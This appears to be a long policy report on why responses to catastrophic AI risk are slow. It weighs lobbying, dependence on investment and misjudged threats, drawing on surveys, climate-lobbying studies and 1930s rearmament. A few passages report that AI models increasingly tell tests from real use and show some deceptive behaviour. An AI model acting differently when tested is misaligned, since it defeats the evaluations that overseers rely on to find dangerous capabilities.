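# Why Responses to Catastrophic AI Risk Are Slow: Economic Interests or Misperception of the Threat

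## The question and the two explanations

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, through misuse or loss of human control, cause mass death or lasting damage to society. An example of misuse is a group designing a pathogen with an AI system's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Governments commissioned this survey of the science after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

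In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) define a catastrophic outcome as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. The researchers stress that these are averages of personal judgement, and $100 billion is a low threshold. The list also includes environmental harm and unemployment, which fall outside this report's definition unless they do lasting damage to society. The study is therefore good evidence that many specialists expect very large losses, but weak evidence about mass death.

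Governments acknowledged dangers of this kind in the declaration that followed the Bletchley summit. More than two years later, Bengio and colleagues found that most measures for managing them were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law. There are two competing kinds of explanation for the delay. The interest account is that decision-makers delay because they, or those they depend on, would lose more from the remedy (the measure that would reduce the risk, such as a licence, a pause or an audit) than they expect to gain. The misperception account is that they delay because they misjudge the probability, size or timing of the harm. The two can overlap, since people sometimes hold a false belief because accepting the true one would be against their interests. A third view is that the response is not too slow.

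### When a response counts as slow

A response is slow if it comes later than the decision-maker's duties and information at the time justified. Whether the danger later struck does not determine whether the decision was sound. For example, a minister who ignored a one-in-ten danger may have judged badly even if it never struck.

A government has a duty to its whole population, while a company has narrower duties to follow the law, honor its contracts, and keep any safety commitments it has published. Because these duties differ, the same delay can be slow for a government but not for a company, even when both have the same information.

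It helps to divide a delay into five steps:

1. A warning appears. Sometimes it does not, or not in time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability before release. Developers also keep much of what they know about their systems private.
2. Someone who can act believes the warning. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and would strike officials as "too far out".
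3. The decider weighs it against everything else that needs money and attention. Another interviewee described what happens when a health ministry asks a treasury to fund "preparedness": the treasury wants to know what that means and what the return is.
4. The decider chooses. Someone convinced that a measure is worthwhile may still hold off, for instance because a rival might not follow.
5. Someone carries the decision out, which takes staff, money and technical skill that many public bodies lack.

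The whole process can take years, even for a mild measure. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* gives the example of SB 53, a law that mainly requires transparency from AI developers. California's legislature passed it in September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Misperception causes delay at the second step, and at the third if the decider accepts that a danger exists but underrates it. Interests cause delay at the third and fourth. Neither explanation covers a failure at the first or fifth. This is a reason to identify the step where a delay arose before naming its cause. Nathan and Hyams draw the same lesson from climate policy, where senior officials have long accepted the science but still do not act decisively, so their beliefs do not explain their inaction.

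Inattention is harder to assign to either explanation. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no room for anything but the next thing. Such a lawmaker has never weighed the danger, so cannot have misjudged it. But incentives strongly influence how lawmakers spend their time, and several interviewees pointed to incentives such as the 24-hour news cycle and budgets that favour visible everyday needs. The study had 16 participants, recruited mainly through contacts, so it can show what kinds of obstacle insiders perceive but not how common each is.

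### When a decider acts

A simple rule connects the two accounts. A decider acts when

perceived probability × share of the harm averted × loss the decider bears > cost the decider bears.

The misperception account concerns the first term and, when people underestimate the size of the harm, the third. The interest account concerns the difference between what the decision-maker loses or pays and what society as a whole does.

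Suppose, as an invented case, that each year there is a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and that a remedy costing $50 billion a year would halve that risk. Society's expected gain is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. The remedy costs half that, so society should adopt it.

Now suppose the decision-maker bears the whole loss and the whole cost, as a conscientious government might, but believes the risk is 0.2%. The expected gain from acting then appears to be $10 billion, against a cost of $50 billion, so the decision-maker waits. Information that raises the estimate above 1% ends this delay, even if the estimate remains below the true figure.

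Suppose instead that the decider believes the correct 2% but bears only 5% of the loss and 60% of the cost. The decider then weighs an expected loss of $5 billion against a cost of $30 billion, and also waits. Better information would not help, because the belief is already correct. The decider would act only if it thought the yearly risk was above 12%, six times the true figure. Changing who pays would end the delay, either through a subsidy that cut the decider's share of the cost below 10% or a liability rule that raised its share of the loss above 30%.

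Real decision-makers may have both problems at once. One who puts the probability at 0.2% and also bears the lopsided shares sees a gain of $0.5 billion against a cost of $30 billion. Correcting the belief raises the gain tenfold, to $5 billion, but this is still less than the cost, so the decision-maker still doesn't act. An observer who saw that the new information did not change policy might wrongly conclude that misperception had played no part.

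The shares do seem lopsided for AI. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap as a market failure in which many harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to pay to prevent them, even when evidence is available. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. Under ordinary company law, a company also cannot lose more than it owns, so the larger the catastrophe, the smaller the share of it that the company bears.

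None of this proves that interests cause the delay. A lopsided share makes waiting profitable, but a decision-maker who never believed the warning would also wait. The older literature that Nathan and Hyams review offers another explanation. People judge probabilities by counting past instances, which they can't do for an unprecedented disaster.

### Five tests

A misinformed decision-maker and a well-informed one with little at stake look alike from the outside. Telling them apart requires evidence about what they do in private, or about how their behavior changes when their beliefs or stakes change. Five tests can provide this evidence.

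| Test | If interests cause the delay | If misperception causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| What do insiders do with their own money and careers? | They protect themselves: they sell, insure or leave while their organisation carries on. | They stay exposed and suffer with everyone else when the harm comes. |
| Does new information change policy? | Little. The justifications for waiting may change while the policy stays. | Yes, soon after credible information reaches the people who decide. |
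| Does speed vary with who pays for the remedy? | Yes. Remedies that burden outsiders or weak groups come quickly; those that burden powerful groups come late, even against similar dangers. | No. Speed follows how visible and familiar the danger is. |
| Do equally informed deciders with different stakes act differently? | Yes. Those with least to lose from the remedy act first. | No. They act alike, and where deciders differ, their beliefs differ. |
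| What follows a warning event, a visible incident that reveals the danger before the worst harm? | Gestures or narrow measures, and a return of resistance as attention fades. | A lasting correction of belief, and then of policy. |

Any one of these can mislead. An AI researcher who stays at a company may doubt the danger, or may believe in it and think that leaving would achieve nothing. The speed of a response can vary with who pays because some remedies are easier to administer. A fair comparison therefore needs remedies of similar difficulty as well as dangers of similar size.

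The last test needs the most care because a warning event can change both beliefs and stakes. A senior government adviser told Nathan and Hyams in late 2019 that the United States changed how it thought about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared that pandemic preparedness would also change only after a disaster. Such a change looks like a correction of belief, but an attack also increases the political risk that politicians personally face if they don't act. Likewise, Just Security notes that states negotiated the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency while people were still feeling the effects of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and says there is no comparably visceral evidence for AI. Both explanations can account for a fast reaction to a disaster. A weak reaction to a clear disaster is more informative because it counts against misperception.

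The fourth test is probably the cleanest because it holds information roughly constant and varies only the stakes. It is also hard to run, since few outsiders can know whether two decision-makers believed the same thing.

### The view that the response is not too slow

Both accounts assume that someone should have acted sooner. Bengio and colleagues explain why this is often unclear, and call the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Just Security describes an older version of the dilemma, which David Collingridge observed about half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify control.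 By the time the harms are plain, control has become costly and slow.

Waiting can be the right choice when research would soon settle the size of the risk and the remedy is hard to reverse. In the invented case, suppose the 2% stands for an even chance that the true yearly risk is either 4% or zero, that one year of research would settle which, and that a government which adopts the remedy cannot withdraw it for the rest of the decade. Ignoring discounting, adopting it now brings an expected net gain of $50 billion a year, or $500 billion over ten years. If the government waits a year and then adopts the remedy only if the danger is real, it has an even chance of gaining a net $150 billion a year for nine years, and otherwise gains and pays nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $675 billion, which is $175 billion more than from adopting the remedy now.

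The case for delay depends on both suppositions. If the year of research settles nothing, waiting loses $50 billion. If the government can drop the remedy after a year, the best course is to adopt it at once and review it later, which is worth $725 billion. So uncertainty justifies delay only if time will resolve it and the remedy is hard to undo.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the first condition holds for the most feared scenario. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the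 asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurement settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

Part of their reason is that organisations require a system to perform minor tasks reliably before they let it make important decisions. A system that followed instructions with disastrous literalness would therefore fail long before it had any power. They accept that AI models already show some deceptive behaviour, and regard it as an engineering problem. But if models increasingly behave differently when someone is testing them, as Bengio and colleagues found, then passing the early tests is less reassuring than the argument requires, and a year of observation may settle less than it appears to.

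Narayanan and Kapoor also object to any rule that multiplies a probability by a loss. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck. Nobody has either basis for estimating the chance of AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and to avoid restrictions on freedom that reasonable people could reject. This is a serious objection to claims that a government is late because some survey reported a 10% risk. But governments still have to judge the risk, because one that declines to restrict a technology has acted as if restricting it would do more harm than good. In effect, Narayanan and Kapoor place the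 burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asks whether AI is normal. As they read him, he accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks the dangers in cybersecurity and biology justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They answer that such restrictions punish toolmakers for what others might do, and would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about that much. They recall that the United States government tried to restrict encryption software but later abandoned the attempt, which would have hampered a foundation of online commerce.

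Much of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan told Persuasion that he disputes the many claims of a transformation within a year or two. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view that within a few years AI systems will automate most of the work of building better ones, and that systems far beyond human ability will follow quickly. He thinks this view should not be dismissed, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that gradual early effects do not show that later ones will also be gradual.

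If the fast view is right, the case for gathering evidence first is much weaker. Transformer makes this argument against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who favours transparency laws now and stricter ones once evidence has accumulated. By his own estimate, "powerful AI" is one or two years away, and SB 53 alone took nearly three years. Some insiders also doubt that there is time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His statement deserves some weight because it goes against his employer's interest in speed, although Just Security observes that companies that call for regulation may partly hope that friendly rules will burden their competitors.

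The view that the response is not too slow is therefore most convincing for licences, bans and other restrictions that are hard to reverse. It does little to justify delaying less burdensome measures that both camps support. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, underwhelming. When they wrote, they could point to no concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. They attribute this to decades of accumulating veto points and procedure that have left the federal government bad at ordinary policymaking, not to interests or misperception. Their account places the failure at the fourth and fifth steps, after the warning has been believed.

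## How lobbying and dependence on investment delay action

Kapoor and Narayanan blame accumulated veto points for the weakness of American AI policy. But a veto point delays a measure only if somebody uses it. Political scientists and economists have described two ways business interests can delay a remedy. The firms that would pay for it may lobby harder than the people it would protect. Officials may also hold back, even without lobbying, because they expect the remedy to reduce investment.

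### Why a few firms can out-lobby the public

The economist Mancur Olson set out the first mechanism in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group gains from a favourable policy whether or not they helped win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. This temptation is weakest in small groups whose members each have a lot at stake.

The invented remedy from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. It costs $50 billion a year and brings expected benefits of $100 billion. Suppose that five companies bear 60% of the cost, or $6 billion each, and that 340 million people share the benefits equally, at about $294 each. Each company would pay up to $60 million to lower the chance of one year of the remedy by one percentage point, and each citizen would pay up to $3 to raise it by the same amount. Together, the citizens would pay up to $1 billion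 and the companies only $300 million, so the public would win if it could collect the money. But no single citizen's $3 makes a difference, so each does better to keep it, while five companies can easily agree to act together.

George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries oppose some regulations but seek others, such as rules that keep out new competitors. An industry knows what a rule is worth to it, while voters, who have to judge a whole government at once, gain little from studying a single rule. Neither theory requires anyone to misjudge the danger.

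### Measuring the effect of lobbying on a climate bill

The effect of lobbying is harder to measure than the amount spent, partly because firms may spend most on bills that are already in doubt. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated the effect for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions across the US economy and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed the bill in 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

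The researchers first had to find out what each company stood to gain or lose from the bill. Companies' own statements may be unreliable, as DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) points out. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes how Meng and Rode used market prices instead. In 2009 and 2010, traders bet on whether the bill would pass, and the price of these bets tracked its perceived chance of passing. If a company's shares tended to fall when that chance rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company. For example, a company whose shares fell by 1% whenever the chance rose by 10 percentage points stood to lose about 10% of its value if the bill became law.

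Meng and Rode then matched these gains and losses with lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more. Those that expected to gain outspent those that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Extra spending brought diminishing returns on both sides. The researchers interpreted these patterns with a game-theoretic model of how companies choose their spending when the outcome also depends on what others spend. They calculated that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to EPIC, the university's energy policy institute. They put the expected cost to society of this drop at $60 billion in climate damage, which implies that the whole bill was worth about $460 billion.

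The estimate depends on the model, since nobody could observe Congress deciding on the same bill without lobbyists. Even if it is right, the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying, so lobbying was only one obstacle. The finding that opponents achieved more with less money is probably the most useful for AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* suggests a reason: a federal law must pass both chambers of Congress and escape a presidential veto, so it is much easier to stop or weaken one than to pass one.

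Meng and Rode also calculated that giving free permits to the right companies would have improved the bill's chances. This would have changed who pays without changing anyone's beliefs about the climate, so the finding fits the economic-interest explanation better than the misperception one.

### AI companies' lobbying and campaign money

A similar estimate for AI would be hard to make. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during much of the debate, so researchers cannot use share prices to work out what these companies stood to lose. The public record mostly shows how much companies spend. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. This is less than a fifth of the Waxman-Markey total, although the two figures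 may not cover the same kinds of spending.

In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed a total of 307 lobbyists, or about one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). The newer companies are catching up with the older ones. From July to September, Nvidia spent about $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, each a record for the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

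These totals are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules, because companies disclose the topics they lobby on but not necessarily which side they take. Anthropic's topics included child safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI's included cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that companies want government support for the industry as much as they want to deter regulation.

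In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This matters for catastrophic risk because a later limit on AI training would be hard to enforce if governments did not know where the chips were. The timing does not prove that the lobbying worked, though, and none of the chips that officials had approved for China by May 2026 had shipped by then.

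AI companies and their leaders also funded election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. They gave through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and through related groups. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

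| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's report just after the November election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The totals are a poor measure of influence. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary although his supporters had almost twice as much money. Leading the Future's high success rate partly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom ran in safe seats and had little record on AI. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida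 but publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

By the autumn, industry money was becoming a liability. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

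Olson's theory may help explain why the public organised over data centres in particular. A data centre imposes visible burdens on people who live near one another. The risk of an AI catastrophe falls on everyone, so each person has less reason to take the lead.

### Attempts to override state laws

Much of the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws with a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that, according to policy analysts, major technology firms are increasingly lobbying for this. Supporters say a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. But if Congress overrode those laws without passing equally strong rules, it would remove an existing remedy.

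Attempts to override state AI laws have so far produced no federal law. The Senate rejected a broad proposal 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous". Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. None of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

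Pressure may have worked better on individual states. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The original law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its replacement is at most indirect evidence about responses to catastrophic risk.

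The difficulty of passing a law therefore hinders the industry when it wants something new from Congress, but helps anyone who wants Congress to do nothing. A spokesman for Leading the Future told NDTV Profit that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against the technology industry in the election, but the party will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, so it would still need some Republican support.

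### Companies that ask for regulation

Some AI companies ask for rules, which seems odd if company lobbying delays action. OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed some California bills, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is untrue of the midterms, in which Public First, with Anthropic's help, outspent Leading the Future.

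One reply is that companies support rules they can easily meet. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California transparency law, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier AI companies (those training the most capable general-purpose models) already followed. In August 2024 OpenAI supported a California bill on labelling AI-generated content but opposed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on the safety of advanced models. Both companies' choices fit Stigler's theory.

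Companies may also accept rules because of what they get in return. A draft bill published in June 2026 by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have required large developers to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. A large company might well prefer this to a growing number of state laws. The draft fits less well with Just Security's suggestion that companies want rules that burden their competitors, since its requirements applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not to smaller rivals.

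In November Trahan proposed changing the pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would not override stricter state laws. If companies that have called for national rules also support this version, it will seem less likely that they mainly want to escape state regulation.

This kind of reply can become impossible to disprove, because it treats a company's opposition to a rule as self-interest and its support as a sign that the rule is harmless. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a company's support for something that clearly costs it money, such as a binding limit on its own training or a government power to block its products. Anthropic's roughly $40 million for Public First Action is some evidence of this kind, because candidates who want more oversight may later vote for rules that go beyond what the company already does. But the money may also improve Anthropic's reputation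 with customers and staff. Staff opinion matters to these companies. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees protested.

High spending on lobbying can also be a response to the threat of regulation, and may then show that companies fear losing. The evidence for AI therefore suggests only that lobbying probably helps to block or soften some measures, but that companies disagree about what they want and often fail to get it.

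### When nobody needs to lobby

The second mechanism would operate even if companies never spoke to officials. Three works developed it: Fred Block's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), Charles Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982), and Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein's *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). The basic argument has four steps:

1. Governments need jobs, growth and tax revenue, both to pay for their programmes and to stay in office.
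2. Private owners decide how much to invest, and they invest where they expect a good return.
3. A proposed rule lowers the return they expect.
4. Officials foresee that investment will fall, so they weaken the rule, postpone it or never propose it.

Lindblom stressed that the punishment is automatic, because each business invests less when it expects less profit. Businesses do not have to conspire or even intend to pressure the government. Block added that officials depend on business confidence whether or not they sympathise with business, although he expected them to have more freedom in a war or a deep depression. If this is right, banning corporate lobbying would not end the delay, and lobbying records would not reveal its cause.

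Przeworski and Wallerstein used a formal model to show that this dependence has limits. Under a 30% tax that applies to profits owners keep for themselves but not to profits they reinvest, an owner who reinvests a dollar gives up 70 cents of spending today. If the dollar grows to $1.10, the owner can later spend 77 cents after tax. The return is still 10%, so the tax does not discourage investment.

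If the government announces the tax a year ahead, however, an owner who invests gives up a dollar of untaxed spending today to have 77 cents later, and so does better not to invest. Governments can therefore impose some costs on owners safely, but owners who expect a new cost may invest less before the policy begins.

For AI, this suggests that fear of losing investment explains governments' reluctance to adopt pauses and caps better than it explains their delay over audits or incident reporting. A company that pays for an audit still has good reason to build its next data centre, whereas a limit on training larger models removes much of that reason.

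### How much US growth depends on AI

Some estimates make US economic growth look almost wholly dependent on AI. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reported that AI investment accounted for nearly 92% of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025. Freedom Bunker's blog post *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) reports that the economist Torsten Slok more recently put AI's share at 65%, and notes that his figures do not subtract imports.

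Imports matter because GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) adjusted for this in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve Board. According to Axios (2026), they found that AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after subtracting them. In the first quarter of 2026 it contributed 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of the total growth of 2.1%. Soto and colleagues caution that their method rests on strong assumptions about which spending to count and how much of it is imported.

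AI investment is important to American growth, but its contribution is smaller and less steady than the largest estimates imply. However, these figures leave out the effect of the stock market. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that rising share prices have also driven much of the growth in consumer spending. If so, a policy that caused AI shares to fall could do more damage to the economy than the investment figures suggest.

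The mechanism depends on what officials believe about AI's contribution to the economy. In a speech quoted by ColoradoBiz, Tom Barkin, the president of the Richmond Fed, called "the AI ecosystem" and wealthy consumers the two engines of the economy. An official who overestimates AI's contribution will also overestimate the economic cost of restraining it. Better information about the danger might not change that official's decision, because the error is about the cost of the remedy.

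There is some evidence that the government protects AI investment when other policies threaten it. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and the Trump administration shielded many of them from its broad tariffs, as Axios reports. But lobbying or rivalry with China could also explain these exemptions. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, argues that governments begin promoting AI because they fear foreign rivals, that this promotion brings in investment, and that lobbying then grows with the investment and weakens regulation.

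The government has also restrained an AI company despite the economy's dependence on the industry. In June 2026 it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS. Delaying one product probably threatens far less investment than a general limit on training would, so the case does not show that a government would accept the larger loss.

### Why restraint could cost more later

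Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that growing dependence on AI could make it politically difficult for governments to restrain its development later, even if they come to want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. As businesses, armed forces and individuals come to rely on AI, the visible losses from stopping its development grow. Investors also fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. People may come to value AI companions or medical advances, or may believe companies' promises of future benefits. AI companies would have more money for lobbying and could use their own systems to persuade the public.

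This weakens the case for waiting, which assumes that the remedy will cost the same later. In the previous section's example of a permanent remedy, waiting a year for research was worth $175 billion more than acting at once, provided that the remedy cost $50 billion a year either way. Waiting loses that advantage if acting now would keep the annual cost at $50 billion but a year's delay would let it rise to about $89 billion. If the research takes two years, a rise to $75 billion is enough.

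Costs may not rise so quickly. Barnett accepts that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI, and the midterm results suggest that wider use does not always bring wider support. He considers dependence difficult but not impossible to reverse, and company influence reversible. He also recommends measures that would cost relatively little now, such as tracking advanced chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These would keep restraint possible without committing a government to it.

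The cost of a later limit would also depend on its design. Barnett suggests that governments could restrict the training of new models while letting people keep using existing ones. This would spare most users, but investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would still lose money. A government that depended on their investment would therefore still have reason to hesitate.

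## How protecting the economic order delays action: British rearmament in the 1930s

A government that fears losing investment worries about growth and tax revenue over the next few years. Some remedies also change who controls the economy, and that change can outlast the danger. According to the most ambitious version of the interest account, leaders can see a threat clearly and still delay because the remedy would disturb the economic order (the existing arrangement of property, taxation, investment and control over production). Rearmament is a hard test of this idea because a country that loses a war may lose its economic order too.

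A policy can threaten the economic order without reducing investment. Suppose a government buys so many weapons that factories have to expand, but also tells their owners what to make and taxes them more heavily. Officials who care only about investment have little reason to object, since total investment may rise even though the owners lose control.

### Narizny's argument

Narizny (2003), in *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither*, applied this idea to rearmament in Britain, France and the United States. His argument runs roughly as follows:

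1. A government that faces a sharply greater foreign threat can build up its own forces, seek allies, or make concessions to the state that threatens it.
2. A major build-up usually requires more progressive taxation, which takes a larger share of higher incomes, and more government interference in the economy.
3. Both hurt the upper classes more than other people, and the resulting shift in political and economic power can last.
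4. Conservative governments protect upper-class interests more than left-wing governments do.
5. Conservative governments are therefore more likely to try alliances and appeasement (concessions meant to avoid war) in place of arms.

The first step draws on *Arms versus allies* (Morrow 1993), which points out that arms and alliances both make a country safer but have different political drawbacks. Arms take resources from the rest of the economy, while an alliance means giving up aims that conflict with the ally's. Each provokes opposition at home, so a government's choice may depend on whose opposition it fears more.

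On this argument, people can oppose rearmament without misjudging the danger. Suppose that defeat would cost everyone 80% of their wealth, and that rearmament would cut the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points. Rearmament is then worth 8% of each person's wealth. If it would cost a factory owner 10% and a worker 2%, the owner opposes it and the worker supports it, although they agree about the threat. If both believed that it would cut the chance of defeat by 20 points, it would be worth 16%, and the owner would support it too. So class interest can explain resistance to rearmament when the danger seems moderate, but not when owners think that ruin is likely and that arms would prevent it.

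Narizny predicted that left-wing governments would do more than conservative ones to strengthen the armed forces, and he tested this on eight periods. Three were British (1895 to 1905, 1907 to 1914 and 1931 to 1939), two were French (1904 to 1914 and 1935 to 1939) and three were American (1938 to 1941, 1948 to 1960 and 1979 to 1986). He found that the prediction held in seven of the eight. If each case were a coin toss, at least seven would go the predicted way only about 3.5% of the time. But the cases are not independent, since Britain and France faced the same German build-up before 1914 and again in the 1930s. The result supports the theory, but eight overlapping cases cannot rule out that other differences between the parties explain it.

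### Who paid for military build-ups

A government can also borrow instead of raising taxes, which would weaken the argument. The Reagan administration borrowed this way in the 1980s, when it raised military spending and cut income tax rates.

In *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?*, Marzian and Trebesch (2025) examined how governments paid for 113 military build-ups between 1870 and 2020, excluding those of the two world wars. A typical build-up lasted five years and raised military spending by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP. Governments paid mostly by borrowing and collecting more tax, and the larger the build-up, the more they borrowed. They rarely cut other spending, which on average kept growing.

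The borrowing did not spare taxpayers for long. *Guns and Butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2026) covers 114 build-ups in 20 countries, this time including wars. Debt rose and later fell, but tax rates and revenues stayed higher for 15 years or more. An earlier version (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025) explains that governments did not reverse the tax increases made during the build-up. A podcast episode about the research, also called *Guns and Butter*, puts the typical rise in top income tax rates at 10 to 15 percentage points.

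These findings support Narizny's claim that rearmament leads to lasting taxes and that people with high incomes pay a good part of them. They do not show that state control of industry lasts as long or that conservative governments rearm less.

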